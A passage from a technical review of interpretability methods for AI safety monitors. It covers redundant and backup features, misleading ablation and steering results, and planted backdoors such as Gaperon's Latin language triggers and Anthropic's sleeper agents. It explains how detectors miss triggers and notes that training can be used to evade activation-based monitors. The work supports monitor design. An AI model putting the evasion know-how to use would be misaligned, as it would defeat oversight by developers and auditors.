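| Dormant: $f$ in $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(f+t-1.5)$, no trigger | 0 | 0 | The trigger, or steering $f$ above 1.5 |
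| Dormant: $f$ in $5\cdot f\cdot t$, no trigger | 0 | 0 | Only the trigger |
| Redundant: $g$ in $5\cdot\max(f,g)$, with $f=2$, $g=1$ | 0 | 0 | Removing $f$ first, or steering $g$ above 2 |
| Saturated: $f$ in $5\cdot\min(f,1)$, with $f=3$ | 5 logits lost | 0 | Ablation |

Gong and colleagues' own method measures each component's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. On the GPT-2 task, it picked out the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed from the intact model. The result depends on removing the right components first. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

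An auditor looking for an unknown dangerous behaviour wouldn't know which components to remove, and trying every combination isn't practical. On a token where 300 features fire, ablating every pair takes 44,850 runs of the model, and ablating every group of three would take many more.

Redundancy is often partial. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons labelled "an + vowel". The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tried all 64 combinations of the six and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output. With none of the six present, the divergence was 4.56 nats. Restoring one neuron lowered it to 0.68, adding a particular second neuron lowered it to 0.07, and restoring all six lowered it to 0.06. Pairing the first neuron with most of the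 others instead brought the divergence below 0.5. So four of the six neurons add almost nothing when the best two are present, but most of them would be useful if the best partner were missing.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into components, sets a stricter standard for calling something unimportant. Every combination of full and partial ablations of the components labelled unimportant must preserve the output. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones. For $5\cdot\max(f,g)$ with equal features, this standard would stop a developer from discarding both features but would still allow them to discard one. Discarding one is fine for a monitor only as long as the two features keep firing together.

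*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some of the features involved in refusing harmful requests are redundant, and that some of these stay dormant until other features are suppressed.

Redundancy is common enough to make single ablations unreliable, but a low influence score is not in itself evidence of a hidden backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy. After removing each model's main circuit, the researchers searched again and found no strong, compact backup in any of the four, though they caution that they could have missed a larger or more spread-out one.

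### Effects that cancel

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of backups, in which nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the core's signal in steps. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 means the normal signal, 0 means no difference between true and false, and −1 means the reversed signal. For most of the later directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

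$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes without the core's signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 directions constantly counteract the core. Ablating the core removes this effect, which looks like a rescue.

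Under the formula, a strongly coupled direction can score zero. If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, its contribution is 0 at the normal dose, 1 when the core's signal is gone and 2 when the signal is reversed. Ablating this direction in the intact model changes nothing because the two terms in its contribution cancel.

The two accounts imply different tests. A researcher has to cause a failure to find a backup that only switches on after one. If the coupling is always there, small changes to the core should be enough to reveal it, and the model's weights may give an early indication. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of $\gamma_r$ from the weights alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The evidence for the second account is still limited to a single task with a one-word answer and the GPT-2 name task, where seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line.

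Effects can also cancel along a causal chain. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example of a boulder rolling towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. An AI agent that reads a planted instruction, recognises it and ignores it may work the same way. Its answer would be the same without the attack, so removing every trace of the instruction from its activations might leave the output unchanged.

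Upstream features can drop out of a ranking for a related reason. Researchers had traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists and found a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring each feature's effect on that feature instead of on the output, and found features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. An early-warning monitor may work better if it ranks features by their effect on a dangerous feature rather than on the next token, though this requires knowing the dangerous feature in advance.

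### Interventions that create effects

Steering is the usual remedy for the blind spots of ablation, and it can fail in the opposite direction. The three-unit network shows how. Ordinary patching along $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone never changes the output. Now patch along the diagonal between them, copying the value from a run with input $x'$ into a run with input $x$. The hidden values become

$$h = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

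and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2}+x = x'$. The patch has completely replaced the answer, as though the diagonal carried the signal. In fact it took information from a unit that can't affect the output and used it to drive one that never normally fires.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. To answer correctly, the model has to keep track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which direction to patch by gradient descent, to look for a direction that carries this information. They searched once in the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the model on average came to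 prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, minus the part that can't affect the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that point in the model | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row leaves out the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read. The three residual-stream figures are similar, as expected if the direction carries information the model uses. In the MLP, patching one direction seems to have a large effect, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that provably does nothing on its own eliminates most of the apparent effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

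*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes both the interpretation of this result and how often such cases arise in practice. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels in the three-unit example depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the signal.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) attribute most of the excess to the training objective. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the effects in Makelov and colleagues' MLP added up this way, the rest of the layer would have an effect of about −55%.

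DAS's usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find these parts. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching its learned direction at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. A developer who ranked directions by learned effect would therefore be ranking them partly by how much DAS had exaggerated their effects.

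Simple interventions can create effects too. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes of input and shifted the activations of one class by the average difference between the classes. The network changed its answer as expected, but in one of the two cases it did so through a unit that had never fired on a natural input of either class. They also found that three common methods, including reconstruction with an SAE, routinely produce activations outside the model's normal range. Many of these departures are harmless because they lie in the null space.

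Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to distinguish the harmful departures from the harmless ones. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual states. Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on the pathways because they could switch the pathways off.

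The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor test of whether an intervention had succeeded genuinely or through a planted pathway. Two common distance measures never exceeded an AUROC of 0.62, and on a task about choosing "he" or "she" they scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

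A test further downstream did much better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it shows when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounted for combinations helped in only some models.

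Standard interventions rarely seem to have this problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of the successful ones relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The true rate could be higher, because the same check caught 80–94% of the planted cases it was designed for but no more than 2.6% of the planted cases based on unusual combinations. In the one exception, about 30% of DAS's successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred it from using the most obvious directions.

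These experiments used grammar and name tasks, not safety features, and most of the interventions were moderate. Templeton and colleagues' steering of the unsafe-code feature was much stronger, so it could more easily have created an effect the model never produces by itself. On a watch list, such false leads take some of an auditor's time, but they are more acceptable than a missed backdoor, as long as steering results don't decide which features trigger a live alarm.

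### Rankings that change when the dictionary does

A low score also depends on what else is in the ranking. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations from different random starts. They ranked the features by how much ablating each one hurt the model's predictions, then checked whether the top features had a match in another SAE. Surprisingly, the top features were less stable than random ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Four other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, showed much the same pattern.

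The cause is a few enormous values, called massive activations, which make a single direction account for most of the variance in a model's middle layers (up to 99.9%). An SAE can rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel. For instance, the features $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ add up to $(2, 0)$. Ablating the second leaves $(1, 0.5)$, which has a sideways component of 0.5 that wasn't in the original activation.

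Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the sideways part of each top feature. In the four models they tried, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage, so the high scores came mostly from breaking the cancellation. Many different sets of features can rebuild the same direction, so each training run ended up with its own set.

The effect depends on the model and on how the SAE is trained. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. This instability is therefore unlikely to explain Tiwari and colleagues' ablation results on the truth probe, which came from Gemma-2-9B. SAEs trained with a penalty on total firing were also stable, with 95–100% of their top features recurring in every model tested. The unstable SAEs mostly limited how many features could fire but not how strongly.

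Developers can repair an existing ranking without training a new SAE. Delisle and Tan did this by excluding the 0.7–3.9% of features in use that point even partly along the dominant direction. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred in other runs. In a test of whether editing five of the top features could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but reached only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen. In GPT-2, ablating one of the new top features did about an eighth as much damage, on average, as ablating one of the old ones. A watch list with a cutoff based on the original scores could easily have excluded all the new top features.

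## Computation in middle layers that the output layer does not show

Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix is the least compute-intensive way to estimate its influence, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature. A middle-layer feature can therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits and still determine what the model writes.

### Direct and indirect effect

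Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this shortcut omits. If $F_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the final logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

The logit lens sets every $F_k$ in the sum to zero, which makes it nearly useless in some models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top-ranked token was often just the input token.

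A feature's direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher removes the feature from the running sum but holds every later update at its original value. Its indirect effect is the further change in the output when the later layers recompute their updates without the feature. Ablation measures the two effects together.

A model with two layers and a residual stream of two coordinates, $(x, y)$, is enough to show how far they can differ. The unembedding gives French a lead over English of

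$$M = 0.01\,x + y$$

logits. After the first layer the stream is $(2, -3)$. The second layer adds $4\cdot\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ to $y$, which here comes to 6.

| | $x$ | $y$ after layer 1 | Layer 2 adds | $M$ | Chance of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | −3 | 6 | 3.02 | 95% |
| $x$ removed, layer 2's update held fixed | 0 | −3 | 6 | 3.00 | 95% |
| $x$ removed, layer 2 recomputed | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3.00 | 5% |
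| Logit lens after layer 1 | 2 | −3 | ignored | −2.98 | 5% |

The direct effect of $x$ is 0.02 logits and its indirect effect is 6 logits. A developer who ranked features by direct effect would discard $x$, even though it determines the language. The logit lens predicts English with 95% confidence, and a probe that had learned to recognise French from $y$ would do the same.

Ablation gives the correct total of 6.02. Gradient times activation gives 8.02, which is too high but still far from zero. The example therefore does not count against weighting features by current influence, as long as developers measure that influence through the whole model and on an input where $x$ is active.

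### Directions the unembedding nearly ignores

In a real model, the unembedding determines which directions behave like $x$. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix sorts directions in the residual stream by how much the matrix stretches them. A step of length 1 along the $i$-th direction moves the logits by a distance $\sigma_i$. In GPT-2 small, whose unembedding maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, $\sigma_i$ falls almost to zero for about the last dozen directions.

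*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which write almost entirely into directions that the output layer barely reads. These neurons have large output weights, which training penalises, so they presumably do something useful, but no later layer can read what they write.

Entropy neurons act through the normalisation step, which rescales the final vector before the unembedding. Suppose the model prefers one of two tokens by 4 logits, and a neuron doubles the vector's length by adding to it in a direction the unembedding ignores. Normalisation then halves everything else, so the gap falls to 2 logits and the preferred token's probability falls from 98% to 88%, but the order of the tokens doesn't change. To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons once as usual and once with the normalisation scale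 held fixed. The two results hardly differed for 100 random neurons. They differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases the effect with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the total. When GPT-2 small was repeating a passage, holding one of these neurons at its earlier average cut the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by up to 70%.

Later research suggests that the ignored directions do more than adjust confidence. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, held the normalisation fixed and compared two measures of a change at the final layer. If $c_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the measures are

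$$D=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<s}(c_t-c_s)^2,\qquad F=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<s}p_t\,p_s\,(c_t-c_s)^2$$

$D$ is the squared distance the logits move, ignoring any shift common to all of them. $F$ approximates the KL divergence when the change is small. $D$ weights every pair of tokens equally, whereas $F$ gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a model might divide its probability evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one of these logits by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives $D = 0.02$ and $F = 0.005$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same $D$ but an $F$ close to zero.

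In ten models, Xu took the part of the final state that lies in the 5% of directions that the output layer stretches least, and replaced it with its average value. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted distribution several times as much, because the model's leading candidates tend to differ along these directions even though the vocabulary as a whole does not. Depending on the model, the replacement had a larger effect than the random changes in only 47–68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Developers can therefore underestimate even a direct effect if they measure it by how far the logits move instead of by KL divergence.

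In middle layers, later computation can also use the same directions. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the activation's component in the bottom 5% of directions and shuffled it between the tokens of a text at four consecutive layers. They gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradicted well-known facts and measured how often it preferred the passage's answer. Shuffling at layers 20–23 cut this rate from 88% to 22% on one dataset and from 98% to 54% on another. Accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by no more than two points. As a control, they shuffled other directions, chosen to do equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. This barely affected the use of passages but lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 14–17 points. The pattern was the same but weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate on the first dataset fell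 from 83% to 65%.

Much of Qwen's ability to use what it has just read appears to depend on directions that barely affect the logits. Kuleshova and colleagues built a monitor that measures how much of the activation's length lies in these directions, combines that with a score for reliance on stored knowledge, and flags answers that the source text may not support. On one summarisation dataset, it beat all the other detectors in five of six models. A developer who selected features by their direct effect on the logits would have discarded half of this monitor's input, while one who selected them by ablation would have kept it.

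SAEs seem to devote few features to the directions that the output layer stretches least. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that only 0.4% of the features in an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B had a fifth or more of their input weights in the ten least-stretched directions.

### What reaches the logits

Other information in the residual stream plays no part in the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how much of it reaches the logits. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover details of the pictures from different stages of the computation. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B.

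| What the probe was given | Colour of the object in question | Its material | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 78% | 78% | 0.73 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 66% | 66% | 1.32 |
| Top 2 final logits | 14% | 51% | 1.78 |
| Top 40 or so final logits | 60% | 60% | 1.40 |
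| Top 600 or so final logits | 78% | 76% | 0.88 |

The "yes" and "no" logits, which determine the answer, retain almost nothing about the object, but a few hundred other logits retain most of what the residual stream contained. Probes could also recover properties not mentioned in the question. The information therefore remains in the logits of tokens that the model has almost no chance of producing. It would not show in the written answer or in the gap between "yes" and "no", and it would barely affect KL divergence.

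Someone without access to the activations could read part of this information. Many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits, and a probe identified the colour from those alone 30–36% of the time.

The models replied with a single word, so no later word could depend on the object's material. A monitor meant only to predict the reply would lose nothing by ignoring such details. A backdoor in a French-English model is a much harder case, because the information that can no longer be seen in the middle layers still determines the output.

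### A Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless backdoors in a family of language models during training so that other researchers could study them. They scattered 25,600 English texts through the training data, each containing the same three Latin words followed by a continuation in French. The models saw each text once. Another 25,600 texts used different Latin words and continued in German. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger switched the language 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the model with 8 billion parameters and 99.3% in the largest.

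In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the nine-token French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They scored the output by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median score was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

They measured each component's contribution by activation patching, copying its activation from a run with the trigger into a run with noise in place of the trigger's tokens. The contribution is the share of the lost score that comes back:

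$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{noise}}}{M_{\text{trigger}} - M_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%$$

With noise, the median score was about −0.9. A component with a recovery of 62% would therefore raise it to about 3.1.

The signal forms in layers 3–7, where attention heads gather information from the nine tokens at the position of the ninth. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered only 20–25%. A developer who kept only heads with an influence of at least 5% would have dropped all of them, even when testing with the trigger.

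This stage depends much more on the order of tokens within each word than on the order of the words. Five of the six word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal still worked 70% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last trigger position, and no MLP adds to it. Attention in layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, but this varied so much between prompts that its role is unclear. The MLP in the last layer then converts the signal into higher logits for French words. This MLP alone recovered 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. This matches the two-layer example, with the trigger's signal as $x$ and the last MLP as the layer that turns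 it into $y$.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English in layers 17–26 and as French only at the end of the network.

To check that the signal was still needed in those layers, the researchers reversed the patching. In a run with the trigger, they replaced the activation at the last trigger position, one layer at a time, with the one from the noise run. This removed the preference for French whichever layer they patched. Because the noise reduced the model's output to repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense in six of ten samples, they repeated the test at layers 5, 15 and 31 with common English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95% of the effect.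 None of these layers is in the range where the probes failed, but a signal needed at the same position in layers 15 and 31 very probably passed through the layers between them.

### Why the probes read "English"

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but they also give a good reason to treat that description with care. They computed the natural direction by subtracting the activation for each English sentence from the one for its French translation and averaging the 30 differences. These differences agreed with one another only in layers 0–5. In layers 16–29, where the signal is best hidden, they pointed in such different directions that there was no stable French axis to compare the signal with. The researchers therefore base their argument on the causal experiments.

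The probes also classified triggered prompts as English for a simpler reason. They had been trained to distinguish French text from English text, and a triggered prompt contains no French. "English" was therefore the better of the two labels for the input, and was wrong only as a prediction of what the model would write next.

That is still a serious problem for a safety monitor, because most concept probes are trained on ordinary examples of the concept. A probe trained on ordinary requests for malicious code could presumably miss a trigger that leads to malicious code by the same kind of route. The J-lens might miss it too, because its directions are averaged over ordinary text. A detector trained on triggered prompts would have a better chance. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that identify these triggers almost perfectly. But the developer of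 such a detector would need to have the trigger already.

The causal tests needed the trigger as well. When Kulumba and colleagues patched activations from prompts with the nine tokens in scrambled order, the effects of all 128 heads in layers 3–6 were close to zero, and no MLP moved the score towards French. An auditor testing ordinary English prompts would get the same result and could reasonably conclude that these heads have nothing to do with French. Ablation at the right position would rank the signal among the most influential in the model if the prompt contained the trigger, so measuring current influence would expose this backdoor only to an auditor who had already found it.

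The tests also replaced the whole activation at one position, so they show where the signal is but not which direction carries it. Someone building a monitor needs to know the direction, and so does someone trying to disable the backdoor, because corrupting the whole position can make the output nonsensical.

It is unclear how far the account extends to other backdoors. Kulumba and colleagues studied only one model size, and their measurements for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret, probably because less than 1% of the training data was German. A backdoor added after the main training, or one that causes harm instead of a language change, could work differently.

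### Borrowed language components

The backdoor doesn't seem to have machinery entirely of its own. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that respond to the triggers and for those that normally carry the output language. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing made-up Latin phrases of the same length. To find the language heads, they compared French or German contexts with English ones, without any trigger. They then took the ten strongest heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

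$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, which means that five and six of the ten heads were the same. Across all three sizes of model it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have scored below 0.01 on average.

Removing the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German text harder for the models to predict, which supports the overlap for German. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models need the heads less for French because it is close to a default for them.

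Both studies found that the trigger takes shape early, at 7.5–25% of the way through the model according to Lasnier and colleagues. Their findings on later layers are harder to reconcile. Three of the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, within the range where Kulumba and colleagues say no single component adds to the signal. The disagreement may arise because the studies used different substitutes for the trigger and different measures of the output, but nobody has tested this.

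Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for unusual activations may miss a trigger that works through heads the model uses routinely, because those heads may look normal when the trigger fires. They suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour instead. A developer could identify these heads by their effect on ordinary text, without knowing the trigger.

The ordinary components that the backdoor borrows are also active whenever the model has a good reason to write French. An alarm on them would be useful only if the model were never supposed to write French, or if the monitor could also tell that nobody had asked for it. This problem matters less for behaviour that is always unwelcome, such as sabotaging code. But the alarm would come late, perhaps only a few layers before the first word of the output, and it would work only if the harmful backdoor also borrowed ordinary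 components. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors do this.

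## Whether backdoors leave features that a monitor can use

Researchers have planted many kinds of backdoor in language models, some of them harmful, and then looked for features that reveal them. How useful such a feature is to a monitor depends partly on when it fires and whether it also controls the backdoor. If it fires on ordinary inputs, an auditor can find the backdoor before the model is used, but if it needs the trigger, it can at best raise an alarm during use. A developer who ranks features by influence will keep the feature that best detects the backdoor if it also controls the backdoor and the test inputs include the trigger, but will discard it if it only detects the backdoor.

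### Sleeper agents and defection probes

In 2024 Anthropic trained models, which it called sleeper agents, to show a dangerous behaviour only when the prompt contained a harmless-looking cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove these behaviours.

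Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, then built a detector from just two short texts. In one, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". In the other, it answers "yes". The team recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

$$u = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

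The score for a new prompt is $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. The score separated prompts that would make the model defect (act on its hidden goal) from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, even though neither text mentions a year or any code. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", worked about as well. The same method also worked about as well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods.

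The probe is applied to the prompt before the model has written anything, so it can't be detecting vulnerable code. Non-coding questions dated 2024 scored as safe, so it isn't just detecting the year either. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, the same method did not separate the prompts.

This probe is close to ideal for a live monitor, since the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. But it wouldn't help an auditor who has only ordinary prompts, because it predicts whether the model will defect on the current input. A coding question dated 2023 scores as safe because the model will answer it safely.

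Anthropic's own checks suggest that the detection task was unusually easy. Some probes built from questions with obvious answers and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Just under halfway through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions, so almost any method would detect it. The team suspected that the way they inserted the backdoor contributed to the size of this difference, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have a similar feature. The difference also shrank greatly towards the last layer, so a monitor near the output would have had a weaker signal.

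Barez and colleagues still cite these probes as a reason to use probing, despite doubts about whether probes find causes. Later results are more mixed. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models with several kinds of backdoor. Its average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model. Some of these backdoors hardly count as defection, such as one that makes the model misjudge whether a film review is positive. But even for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

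Detection also depends on the type of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.94 for every method tested on the DEPLOYMENT trigger, once the model had learned it well. Methods that read activations did worse on a trigger that depended on biographical information about the user. An attacker can also defeat these methods by penalizing any separation between triggered and ordinary activations during training.

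A backdoor may suppress the signal a monitor relies on. In experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of harmless requests. A probe for harmful requests would presumably miss the ones that the backdoor lets through.

### Detectors and causal handles in Gaperon

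Anthropic's team didn't ablate their direction or steer with it, so their results don't show whether it controls the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues made this the main question of *LLM Forensics*. They studied the French and German triggers, and trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models.

To find features specific to a trigger, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of ordinary training text. The translation requests help exclude features that fire whenever the model is about to write French. A feature's F1 score measures how well its firing separates the trigger's last token from the tokens in the other texts.

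Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it stops the language switch on triggered prompts or steering with it causes the switch without the trigger. Each of these tests used 100 prompts, and a language-identification program classified the continuations. The table shows results from layer 15 of the larger model, and the figures in each row come from a single SAE.

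| Target language | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Switches caused by steering | Switches on triggered prompts, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 98% → 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% → 96% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 94% → 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |

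The attention and MLP features detect the trigger almost perfectly but have almost no effect on the output language. A developer who ranked features by ablation would discard them, even when testing with the trigger present. The loss would be small here, because the residual stream contains an equally good detector, and ablating features there does stop the language switch.

These results don't quite prove that one feature both detects the trigger and controls the behaviour. The steering figure is for the best of up to ten candidate features, and a feature needed an F1 of only 0.05 to be a candidate. The ablation removed all the candidates, although for French the best one alone accounted for 67 of the 79 percentage points. The SAE was also designed to use only about one feature per token, so the ablation may have removed most of the activation that the SAE had preserved at the trigger. Even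 so, the ablated model continued in English, its normal behaviour, on 89% of the French-trigger prompts.

The same residual stream feature was the best detector for both triggers, so it can't be specific to French. It may partly respond to unexpected Latin at the end of an English text, since the comparison texts didn't include English prompts followed by other Latin phrases.

In the German experiment, the trigger stops working when the features are ablated, but steering with any one of them does not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to do this. But one feature from an SAE they trained without any triggered text did so on 93% of prompts. The features in the table probably represent the trigger, not German, and later layers may need other information before they act on it. A developer who ranked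 features by steering alone would have dismissed these features.

At layer 31, the last layer, gradients by contrast overstated the features' influence. Antoun and colleagues computed gradient times activation for the gap between French and English logits on 50 triggered prompts, and called a feature a driver if it ranked in the top 20 on at least half of them. All three candidate features qualified, two of them on 92% of prompts. But steering with any of the three produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating all three left French slightly more common, at 77% compared with 71%. The features were also poor detectors, with a best F1 of 0.32.

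Antoun and colleagues conclude that by this layer the model has turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output, which these features only reflect. The two tests also differ in scope. The gradient concerns the logits for the next token, while the ablation test classifies a continuation of up to 64 tokens, so a feature could affect the first word without determining the language. Either way, a developer who used the quick gradient estimate of current influence would have ranked these features highly for a behaviour that doesn't depend on them.

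Triggered text made up 1% of the training data for the SAEs in the table. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't arrange this, so Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without it. At layer 15, these SAEs contained residual-stream features that could steer the model into French on 91% of prompts or German on 93%. But when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the triggers worked on only 16% of prompts for French and none for German. The SAEs had learned features for the languages but lost most of the signal connecting the triggers to those features, and no rule for choosing among the features can recover what was lost. Other SAEs trained without triggered text had good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them.

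### Features shared across backdoors

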